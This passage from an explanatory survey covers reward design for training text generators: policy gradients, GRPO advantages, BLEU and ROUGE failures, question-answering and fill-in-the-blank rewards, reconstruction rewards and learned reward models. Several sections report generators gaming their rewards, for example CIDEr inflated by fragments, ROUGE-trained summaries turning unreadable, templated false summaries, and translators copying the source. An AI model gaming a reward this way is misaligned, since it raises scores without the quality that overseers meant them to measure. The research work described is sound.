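# Replacing reference-based metrics with learned or unsupervised rewards when training text generators

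## Training text generators on a score

A text generator is a program that takes an input and writes text, such as a translation of a sentence, a summary of an article, a caption for a picture, or a reply to a question. Developers usually train one in two stages. First, a neural network learns to imitate text that people wrote. Then the network writes its own outputs, some procedure scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call this score the *reward*.

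For years, research on translation and summarisation mostly computed the reward by counting the words and phrases that an output shared with a *reference*, an answer that a person had written for the same input. BLEU and ROUGE are the best-known of these *reference-based metrics*. References are expensive to write, and in an open-ended task such as conversation no single answer can represent all the good ones. Researchers have therefore built other rewards from models fitted to human ratings, from unlabelled text, and from the generator's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. The training procedure is much the same for all of them, and a score has to meet stricter requirements for training than for testing.

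### Imitation and its limits

A generator writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For an input $x$, the probability of a whole output $y$ is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, treat translation and summarisation as two cases of this formula, with the source sentence or the document as $x$. Maximum-likelihood training takes a reference $y^*$ and adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

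$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid y^*_{<t},x)$$

The reference's next word adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the network gives it a probability of 0.05.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed to two defects in this procedure. The first, which they called *exposure bias*, is that the network always receives the reference's earlier words as context during training, but receives its own earlier words in use. If it makes a mistake, it then faces contexts that training never covered, where further mistakes are likely. The second is that the loss scores individual words, while researchers test the finished text with a metric such as BLEU. BLEU cannot directly replace the loss because gradient descent needs a function that changes smoothly with the parameters, and a count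 of matching phrases does not.

An earlier remedy, Data as Demonstrator, mixed the network's own words into the context but kept the reference's word at each position as the target. That target may not fit the new context. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has so far written "I took a walk", so the target for the next word is "walk" again.

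### Learning from sampled outputs

Reinforcement learning deals with both defects. The generator becomes a *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs given an input, and each choice of the next token is an action. The policy samples a complete output $y$, called a *rollout*, and receives a reward $r(y)$ only after the last token. Training maximises the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]$.

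The method for doing so, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and rests on one identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Hence

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In practice, the program samples an output, computes its reward, and raises the output's log-probability in proportion. Because the formula uses the value of $r$ but not its derivative, anything that returns a number can serve as the reward, such as a phrase count, another neural network, or a rule that compares two answers.

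The estimate is noisy, though. BLEU is never negative, so every sampled output with a score above zero gets a push upwards, the bad ones merely a smaller push than the good. The usual cure is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ and weight each output by $r(y)-b$. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output, this leaves the expected gradient where it was:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

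The baseline $b$ can be chosen in several ways. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression model to predict it. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used a simpler baseline, the reward of a second caption that the policy generates greedily by taking the most likely word at each step. If a sampled caption scores 0.9 and the greedy one 0.7, the sampled caption gets a weight of +0.2; if it scores 0.6, the weight is −0.1. Training therefore makes a sampled caption more likely only when it scores higher than the greedy one. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, replaced the greedy baseline with another that needed no extra computation and reported better results.

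Much current work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The standard algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same input and standardises their rewards:

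$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The *advantage* $\hat A_i$ weights every token in rollout $i$. The objective also clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, so moving the probability past the clipping limit in one update does not improve the objective further.

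*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a reward that is 1 if the final answer matches the stored one and 0 if not. If one of four rollouts for the question "What is 17 × 6?" is correct, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Rollout's answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
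| 112 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 96 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 107 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If two of the four answers had been right, the advantages would have been +1 for the right ones and −1 for the wrong ones. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every difference would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. A single correct answer in a large group gets a large advantage, which is 7.9 with 64 rollouts, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method and describes a proposal to stop dividing by the standard deviation. That change would put less weight on hard questions with a few correct answers, which may be the ones the model can learn most from.

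These details matter more when the reward can be wrong. If only one rollout gets a high reward, and gets it by mistake, that rollout has the largest advantage in the group. Standardising also magnifies trivial differences. Suppose a learned reward gives four equally good summaries 0.499, 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, as large as if the summaries really differed in quality. Because only differences within the group count, the least bad of four bad outputs still becomes more likely.

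Most recipes add a brake, the *KL penalty*. It charges the policy for moving away from the distribution $\pi_0$ with which this stage of training began, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. PPO recipes for language models usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token. A token whose probability has doubled since training began then lowers the reward by $\beta\times 0.69$, or 0.028 at the $\beta=0.04$ used in *DeepSeekMath*. In PPO, the penalty was meant to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where increases in reward still improve quality. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss instead, which keeps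 it out of the advantage calculation. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the KL term in a setting where a rule checks each answer.

### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU, which IBM researchers devised for machine translation, starts from *n-grams*, runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4 it takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference, called the precision $p_n$. An n-gram earns credit only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so writing "the the the" gains little. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, and a brevity penalty (BP) corrects for that. With $c$ as the length of the output and $r$ as the length of the reference,

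$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac14\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

The designers meant the counts to run over a whole test set, with $c$ and $r$ as total lengths.

Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) instead scores summaries mainly by recall. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and its recall form divides that sequence's length by the reference's.

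Such counting can score a wrong sentence above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "the committee rejected the plan on Monday". The output "the committee accepted the plan on Monday" reverses the meaning, but it shares more words with the reference than "on Monday the panel turned down the proposal", which preserves the meaning.

| | Near-copy, wrong | Paraphrase, right |
|---|---|---|
| 1-gram precision | 6/7 | 4/8 |
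| 2-gram precision | 4/6 | 1/7 |
| 3-gram precision | 2/5 | 0/6 |
| 4-gram precision | 1/4 | 0/5 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 6/7 = 0.86 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

The paraphrase gets a BLEU score of exactly zero because it has no matching n-grams of at least one length, which makes the geometric mean zero. This is rare over a whole test set but common for single sentences, so programs that score sentences individually smooth the counts, for instance by adding a small constant.

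Real systems produce similar cases. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) compared two translations of an Arabic sentence about an Iranian minister who boycotted a conference. The two had similar numbers of matching n-grams, but two judges gave one translation 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy and the other 5 and 4. The better translation got no credit for "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", or for "interfering" where it had "meddling". The paper also showed that BLEU constrains word order very little. In another translation, of 18 words, ten matching bigrams join the words into eight pieces, which can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways without lowering the score.

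### Training on the metrics

Ranzato and colleagues trained neural generators directly on BLEU and ROUGE with an algorithm called MIXER. Earlier attempts to optimise test metrics had either covered only linear models or needed a great many samples. Plain REINFORCE from a random start never converged in reasonable time, which is unsurprising given some 10,000 possible words at each of ten to thirty steps. MIXER starts with a network already trained by maximum likelihood. It first applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each output and the maximum-likelihood loss to the rest, then extends REINFORCE towards the front in steps until it covers the whole sentence. ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 to 16.22 (on a scale of 100) on headline writing, and BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English translation.

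Gains on one metric did not always carry over to others. The headline generator trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the network trained only by imitation. Rennie and colleagues saw the same in captioning when they trained on METEOR, an overlap metric that also matches word stems and synonyms. METEOR rose from 24.1 to 25.9, but CIDEr, which compares a caption with several human ones, fell from 90.9 to 80.5, and BLEU fell from 28.6 to 25.3. Training on CIDEr raised all four metrics they measured, though none of these is a human rating.

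They also found an early case of *reward hacking*, in which the reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. In some runs, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gain in CIDEr, even though the version they used had safeguards against gaming. They fixed this by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word, so that unfinished captions lost reward. BLEU is also still used as a reward. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) introduced a version for graphics processors that scores each sentence in a batch separately, because one score for the whole batch gives reinforcement learning only a weak, averaged signal.

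### Agreement with human judgement

The case for any automatic score depends on how well it agrees with human judges, and several statistics measure this. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation does the same for ranks. *Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs that the score and the judges put in the same order, so random guessing averages 50%. Kendall's $\tau$ is agreeing pairs minus disagreeing pairs, divided by all pairs; without ties, it equals twice the pairwise agreement minus one. Suppose people rank four summaries A, B, C, D and a metric ranks them B, A, C, D. Five of the six pairs agree, so pairwise agreement is 83% and $\tau$ is 0.67. The Spearman correlation is 0.8.

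What is being ranked matters even more. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, reported correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 between BLEU and two groups of human judges on Chinese–English translation. Those figures were calculated from five averages, for three machine systems and two human translators. Lin likewise correlated systems' average ROUGE scores with their average human scores. Such results can depend on a single system. In an Arabic–English evaluation with seven entries, Callison-Burch and colleagues found that the entry people ranked first came sixth on BLEU. The squared correlation between BLEU and judged adequacy was 0.14 with that entry and 0.87 without it. English speakers had helped edit that entry's output, while the other six systems were automatic, so BLEU may be reliable only for comparing similar systems.

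GRPO compares rollouts for the same input rather than whole systems, so a reward needs *output-level agreement*, meaning that it ranks different outputs for the same input as people do. A high system-level correlation is weak evidence of this. Suppose a metric's error on a single output has a standard deviation of ten points. If the errors are independent, the average over 500 outputs has a standard error of only about 0.45 points, which is precise enough to separate two systems that are two points apart. But in a group of four rollouts, the error on each score still has a standard deviation of ten points. Random errors partly cancel over many updates, but consistent errors do not. If a metric gives extra points for length, for example, training will favor longer outputs.

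Pooling outputs from many inputs can also be misleading. A reward that gave 0.9 to every output for an easy input and 0.3 to every output for a hard one could correlate well with human ratings, since people also tend to rate outputs for easy inputs higher. But all outputs for the same input would get the same reward, so every advantage within a group would be zero.

### Which human input each reward needs

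A *reference-free* reward needs no references while the generator trains, but building the reward may have required them. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, point out that many reference-free methods need human judgements or parallel texts for their own training, and call the approach "by no means cost-free". In one common design, developers score outputs with a reference-based metric, then fit a model to predict those scores from input and output alone. The finished model needs no references, but the scores it learned from depended on them and included the metric's errors. Other designs use a classifier, trained on sentence pairs that people labelled for another purpose, to check whether a source text supports a summary. The table sorts rewards by what people must supply for the task itself and lists other dependencies that may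 be hidden.

| Reward type | How it scores an output | Human input for the task | Human input that may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based | Overlap or match with a reference (BLEU, ROUGE, a stored answer) | A reference for each training input, though another model can write it | The choice of what counts as a match |
| Learned from ratings | A model that predicts human scores or preferences | Ratings or comparisons of outputs | The raters' instructions and habits; the text the model first learned from |
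| Computed from unlabelled text | Correspondence between input and output, or fluency under a language model | No task labels | Parallel texts or labelled data behind the scoring model |
| Taken from the model itself | Confidence, agreement among rollouts, or the model's own verdicts | No task labels | Human text and any human-rated examples in the model's earlier training; the choice of questions |

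## Rewards computed from unlabelled text

A program can check some properties of a summary against the article itself, without a human-written summary. Researchers had a practical reason to try this, because training on ROUGE could make a summariser's prose much worse. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three versions of a network on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news stories with the bullet-point highlights that the outlets published beside them. The first version only imitated the highlights. The second started from the first and then trained on ROUGE-L alone, using the self-critical baseline of Rennie and colleagues. The third mixed the two objectives. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

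| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-only version had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the lowest ratings. Its summary of a motor-racing report scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the imitation version, but ended in fragments such as "In 11 races. . The race." Adding the imitation loss repaired the prose, probably because that loss penalises word sequences that people rarely write. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

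### Questions taken from the article

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, kept this way of training and changed the reward. A good summary, they reasoned, should let a reader answer questions about the article. Their program scores a summary as follows:

1. It finds the named entities in the article, such as people and places.
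2. It blanks out one entity at a time, which turns a sentence into a question. "The firm opened a plant in Leeds" becomes "The firm opened a plant in ___", and the answer is "Leeds".
3. A question-answering (QA) model looks for each answer in the summary, without seeing the article.
4. The program scores the answers and averages over the questions.

The two ways to score an answer are F1 and confidence. F1 measures word overlap with the right answer. If the right answer is "Angela Merkel" and the QA model returns "Merkel", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Confidence is the probability that the QA model gives to the right answer. Because the QA model was trained on ordinary prose, it may give a low probability to a name in a garbled sentence, so confidence partly reflects readability.

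An earlier metric, APES, took its questions from the reference summary. Taking them from the article removes the need for a reference, but it also loses the information about which facts a person thought worth keeping. The article yields a question for every entity in it, important or not. The QA model also relied on human input, since it was BERT, a pretrained language model, further trained on SQuAD, a large set of questions and answers that people wrote about short passages.

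To test the scores, Scialom and colleagues reused the ratings from the experiment by Paulus and colleagues and calculated Spearman correlations.

| Score | Needs a reference summary | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| QA F1, questions from the reference | Yes | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| QA confidence, questions from the reference | Yes | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fluency under BERT | No | 0.21 | 0.08 |
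| QA F1, questions from the article | No | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| QA confidence, questions from the article | No | 0.33 | 0.31 |

QA confidence did best, but it still predicts the raters' judgements only weakly. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, its correlation of 0.33 means it would order about 61% of pairs as the raters did, compared with 54% for ROUGE-L, which had a correlation of 0.13, and 50% for guessing. The sample was small, with summaries from three systems for either 100 or 50 articles (Scialom and colleagues give both figures). The test was also unusually hard for ROUGE because one of the systems had been trained to maximise ROUGE-L and wrote high-scoring, unreadable text, whereas nobody had yet trained a system to exploit the QA scores.

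They then fitted a formula to the ratings. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, predicted the geometric mean of readability and relevance from different sets of scores. They repeated this on 1,000 random splits of the data, and the best set gave

$$r = 0.8576\,\text{ROUGE-L} + 2.274\,\text{QA}_{\text{conf}} + 0.6413\,\text{QA}_{\text{F1}}$$

Both QA scores use questions from the article, but the full reward still needs a reference summary for ROUGE-L and human ratings for the coefficients.

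### Training on the question-answering reward

Each run began with a summariser trained on CNN/Daily Mail's 287,113 training pairs, and combined the imitation loss with the reward. The loss and the reward had equal weight in the runs with QA scores. In three runs, half of the training data consisted of articles without references, which came from social media, CNN/Daily Mail's validation set or its test set. Only the QA scores could be computed for these articles, so ROUGE-L's weight was doubled on the other half. Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 articles.

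| Reward | ROUGE-L | QA confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 37.44 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and QA, equal weights | 38.33 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and QA, fitted weights | 37.94 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted, plus social-media posts | 37.88 | 41.54 | 6.60 | 6.26 |
| Fitted, plus validation articles | 38.23 | 41.75 | 6.40 | 6.75 |
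| Fitted, plus test articles | 37.96 | 42.14 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human-written highlights | | | 7.27 | 7.40 |

All the runs with QA scores beat imitation on relevance, but none beat it on readability. Unlabelled text helped most when it resembled the test material. Social-media posts raised relevance by only 0.05, while validation articles raised it by 0.54. The run on test articles did not use their reference summaries, but its score of 6.80 measures how well the summariser adapted to documents it had already been trained on. That may suit a user with a fixed archive to summarise, but the score is weaker evidence of performance on new articles.

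The fitted reward also did not reflect a difference in readability. Scialom and colleagues applied its formula to the average scores of the equal-weights run and the fitted-weights run and got about 136.4 for both, but human raters scored the two a full point apart on readability.

### Filling in the blanks

In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) trained a summariser without reference summaries. They started from GPT-2, a language model trained on web text, and rewarded it for coverage and fluency within a word limit.

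For coverage, a program picks the 15 words most distinctive of an article, judged by how often they appear there compared with other articles, and blanks out every occurrence. A BERT model then reads the summary next to the blanked article and fills in the gaps. Some gaps are easy to fill from the surrounding text alone. BERT got 33.4% of them right with an empty summary, so the score subtracts that part:

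$$\text{Coverage}(D,S)=\text{Acc}(D,S)-\text{Acc}(D,\varnothing)$$

Here $\text{Acc}(D,S)$ is the share of gaps in document $D$ that BERT fills correctly given summary $S$, and $\varnothing$ is the empty summary. Given the human-written CNN/Daily Mail summaries, BERT filled 72.6% of the gaps correctly, which gives a coverage of 0.392.

Coverage alone does not reward grammatical sentences, because the blanked words are rarely articles or pronouns. The second score, fluency, therefore measures how probable the summary is under a language model tuned on news, rescaled to roughly between 0 and 1. The total reward is fluency plus five times coverage. Laban and colleagues enforced brevity with a length limit instead of a score, and trained separate models for summaries of about 10, 24 and 46 words.

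The summariser still learned shortcuts, three of which were blocked by subtracting 2 from the score of any summary that used them. This is a large penalty, since an average human-written summary scores about 2.6.

- Some summaries repeated themselves. The fine applies to any summary that contains the same three-word sequence twice.
- Others ran into the word limit in mid-sentence. A summary now has to finish with an end marker.
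- In one run the model wrote every summary as "X talks with Y about the Z" and slotted in names from the article. This earned a small but reliable coverage score and was often false. The program now keeps the last 100 summaries and fines the model when one word fills the same position in more than half of them.

Laban and colleagues also froze the two scoring models, because models trained together might learn to raise the reward without improving the summaries. Each rule was broken by at most 5% of the finished systems' summaries.

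The Summary Loop scored 37.7 on ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail. TextRank, an older unsupervised method that extracts whole sentences, scored 35.2, and supervised systems ranged from 36.4 to 44.1. Copying an article's first three sentences scored 40.3. News reports usually open with the main facts, and the Summary Loop also relied on this, since Laban and colleagues trained its coverage model on each article's first 50 words in place of a summary. That substitute might work much less well for fiction or meeting transcripts.

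The trained model's summaries were not better than the human-written ones, although they scored higher on both of its own measures, with 0.404 against 0.392 for coverage and 0.627 against 0.612 for fluency. The first author checked 200 of the model's summaries without knowing which system had written each one, and found that 24% contradicted the article and 18% contained an ungrammatical sentence. The figures were 11% and 7% for a supervised system that mostly copied from the article. One article described religious weddings falling out of favour, but the model's summary described couples "opting for religious ceremonies". A coverage score has trouble catching this kind of mistake because the summary contains the right keywords and only the relation between them is wrong.

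The Summary Loop was more convincing as a starting point for training on reference summaries. A summariser that started from it and then learned from 10% of the reference summaries scored 38.7 on ROUGE-1, compared with 38.4 for one that started from GPT-2 and learned from all of them.

### Reconstructing the input

Another way to check a translation is to translate it back. If an English sentence is translated into German and back and comes out much the same, the German version probably kept its meaning. Researchers call this *dual learning*, and *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extended it to tasks that can't naturally be reversed. For example, the answer "8" can't be turned back into the original arithmetic problem, since countless problems have that answer. Even in translation, a poor back-translation can make the reward inaccurate. If the model translates the German "schnelle" as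 "fast" where the source had "quick", a correct translation loses reward.

DuPO splits the input $x$ into a known part $x_k$ and an unknown part $x_u$. The model answers the whole problem, giving $y$, and then tries to recover only the unknown part, $\hat{x}_u$, from $y$ and $x_k$. The reward shrinks as the distance $d$ between the recovered part and the original grows:

$$r(x,y)\propto\exp\big(-\lambda\, d(x_u,\hat{x}_u)\big)$$

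The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how steeply the reward shrinks as the distance between the recovered input and the original grows. Suppose the task is to add 3 and 5. If the model answers 8, it can subtract the known 3 and recover 5, which matches the original. If it answers 9, it recovers 6 and loses reward. In mathematics, the distance is a simple test of equality. For translation, She and colleagues suggest BLEU, an overlap metric, with the source sentence in place of a reference translation.

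To test DuPO, She and colleagues applied it to Seed-X-7B-Instruct, an open translation model, and evaluated the result on 756 language pairs. COMET, a translation metric fitted to human ratings, rose from 87.0 to 89.1, and BLEU rose from 28.8 to 30.3. On a separate test, human experts gave the trained model an average of 3.67 out of 4, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o and 3.44 for Google Translate. The main human comparison did not include Seed-X as it was before DuPO training, so the evidence for an improvement comes from the automatic metrics. In mathematics, accuracy on four competition benchmarks rose by an average of 6.4 points. The researchers call the feedback annotation-free, although their translation data also included 7,000 parallel entries from Flores-200, a set of human translations whose test portion they used for the automatic evaluation.

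A translation model rewarded for reconstruction can score perfectly by copying the source instead of translating it. *Improving Long-Context Translation via Self-Supervised Dual Learning* describes a reward for whole documents that filters out copying and passages that drift into another language before scoring reconstruction and fluency.

Arithmetic has a subtler version of the problem, because reconstruction can catch inconsistency but not a mistake the model makes in both directions. Suppose Tom has 12 apples and gives away 5, but the model misreads this as receiving 5 and answers 17. If it makes the same mistake when working backwards from its answer, it will subtract 12 from 17, recover the 5 and receive the full reward.

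### Reasoning before the next words

Ordinary text is another source of reward. The model predicts how a document continues, and the actual continuation serves as the correct answer. Language models already learn from this task during pretraining, but they predict each token directly. Three methods from 2025, which have similar names, make the model write out some reasoning first and reward that reasoning based on how well the model then predicts the text.

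In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT), Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 if the model's prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, after using a smaller model to filter out tokens that were easy to guess. On the hardest held-out tokens, the trained model reached 23.75% accuracy. The original model reached 20.43% when it predicted directly but 1.41% when it reasoned first, so much of the training went into making reasoning useful for this task at all. The benefit partly carried over to MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, where accuracy in reasoning mode rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

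**RLP.** Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. It measures how much a piece of reasoning $c_t$ raises the probability of the true next token $x_t$:

$$r(c_t)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_t\mid c_t,\,x_{<t})}{\bar{p}_\phi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model gives the true token after reasoning. The denominator is the probability that a slowly updated copy of the model, $\bar{p}_\phi$, gives the same token without reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is $\log 2.5 = 0.92$. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The average reward over the text equals the reduction in the ordinary prediction loss.

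Hatamizadeh and colleagues let the copy lag behind the model partly to discourage reward hacking. Their update rule leaves it no way to do so. For each position the program samples a group of $G$ pieces of reasoning (16 in most experiments) and weights each by

$$A_i=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar{r})$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward. The prediction without reasoning is the same for every member of the group, so it cancels when the mean is subtracted. Training favours whichever reasoning gives the true token the highest probability, whatever the copy predicts. The copy is still useful for telling whether reasoning helps at all. The rule also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so trivial differences within a group stay trivial.

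On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, RLP raised the average over a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text reached 30.9%. RLP needs far more computation per token, but in a separate experiment it still scored 43.4% against 38.0% when ordinary pretraining got 35 times as much text to equalise computation. A 12-billion-parameter model went from 42.8% to 61.3% with RLP. The gap between the 12-billion-parameter models with and without RLP shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after both had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains "compound" with later training. Standard training would apparently have supplied much of the early advantage anyway. On the smaller model, RLP scored 1.7 points higher than RPT with equal text and 7.2 points higher with equal computation.

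*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (RLPT; Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict whole sentences instead of tokens. The model predicts the next sentence, or a missing one in the middle of a passage, and a second language model judges whether the prediction means the same as the real text. At first the judge saw only the target sentence, which was too strict because predictions often ran on into the content of later sentences. Li and colleagues then showed the judge several sentences and asked whether the prediction matched the beginning of them. On a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. RLPT has to start from a model already fine-tuned on instruction data, and these gains are measured against that model. The training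 text also included curated questions and answers.

### Whether held-out text is a reference

By the usual definition, RPT, RLP and RLPT all use references, because the input is the first part of a document and the answer is what its author wrote next. RLPT's instructions to the judge label that text "Reference". *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls it "latent ground truth" and classes such rewards as external, unlike rewards from a model's own confidence or from majority voting among its answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls methods "reference-dependent" if they score outputs against an available target, and notes that people may have created the target.

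These methods remove the cost of commissioning references. That is a real saving if ordinary documents work nearly as well as material selected for teaching. RPT's main experiment cannot show whether they do, because it used competition problems with worked solutions. RLP provides better evidence. Training its small model on academic papers raised the model's average from 34.2% to 41.7%, close to the 43.4% it reached on a curated reasoning collection of the same size.

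These rewards share a weakness with reference-based metrics, because a document records only one of many good continuations. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a physics text reads "Electric force grows with charge" and continues with "size". A model that predicted "magnitude" would be right about the physics but earn no reward under RPT. Under RLP, reasoning that pointed to "magnitude" would still earn some reward if it also made "size" more likely. RLPT's judge accepts different wording, but a sensible sentence on another point scores zero. This weakness matters less when the aim is better reasoning than when it is better writing, since a model can reason well without reproducing the physics text.

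In the rewards for summaries, by contrast, Scialom's questions and Laban's blanks come from the input article, so the program has no human-written answer to match. These rewards also lack a person's judgement about what to leave out, which a reference summary would have provided. They rely instead on named entities and word frequencies, neither of which is a good guide to which facts matter.

Testing all of these methods still required human answers or ratings. The summarisation studies needed people to find the unreadable sentences and false claims that the rewards had missed. RPT, RLP and RLPT mainly report accuracy on exam and competition questions with stored answers, which shows that the models reason better but not whether people would prefer what they write.

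## Rewards learned from human ratings

Human ratings can be used to build the reward as well as to evaluate the final outputs. People rate a few thousand outputs, a model learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions serve as rewards for as many new outputs as training needs. The model needs only the input and the output, so the generator can train on inputs for which nobody has written a reference. Scialom and colleagues had used ratings to set just the three coefficients of their formula. A neural network can learn far more than three coefficients from ratings, but it cannot learn about faults that the raters overlooked.

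### Learning to predict ROUGE

In an earlier version of the idea, the reward model learned from ROUGE scores instead of human ratings. Gao, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*, summarised clusters of news articles in at most 100 words by selecting sentences. For each training cluster, they drew 3,000 random summaries and scored them against human-written ones, using ROUGE-1 plus twice ROUGE-2. They then fitted a linear model to order pairs of summaries as these scores did. Its inputs were simple features, such as repetition, named entities and how closely the summary's word frequencies matched the articles'. For each new cluster, they trained a new policy on the learned reward, which took about 34 seconds and needed no reference summary.

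On three test collections, the learned reward had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 to 0.62 with the ROUGE-based ranking. Matching word frequencies, with no learning, gave 0.53 to 0.57. The summaries scored about as well on ROUGE as those of supervised neural systems, but the reward reproduced ROUGE's mistakes.

Gao and colleagues also proved a guarantee. Rank all the possible summaries of an input, with 1 for the worst and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ for the best. Suppose the learned rank of every summary is within $\epsilon$ of its true rank $\sigma^*$, and reinforcement learning comes within $\delta$ of the best achievable learned rank. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

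$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}[\sigma^*(y)]\ge|\mathcal{Y}|-\delta-\epsilon$$

However, $\epsilon$ is the largest error on any summary, not the average error. If one of 1,000 summaries has a true rank of 100 but the learned reward puts it at the top (rank 1,000), $\epsilon$ is at least 900 and the guarantee is nearly useless. Such a summary can exist even when the overall correlation is good, and training will tend to find it because it searches for high scores.

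### Ratings of 2,500 summaries

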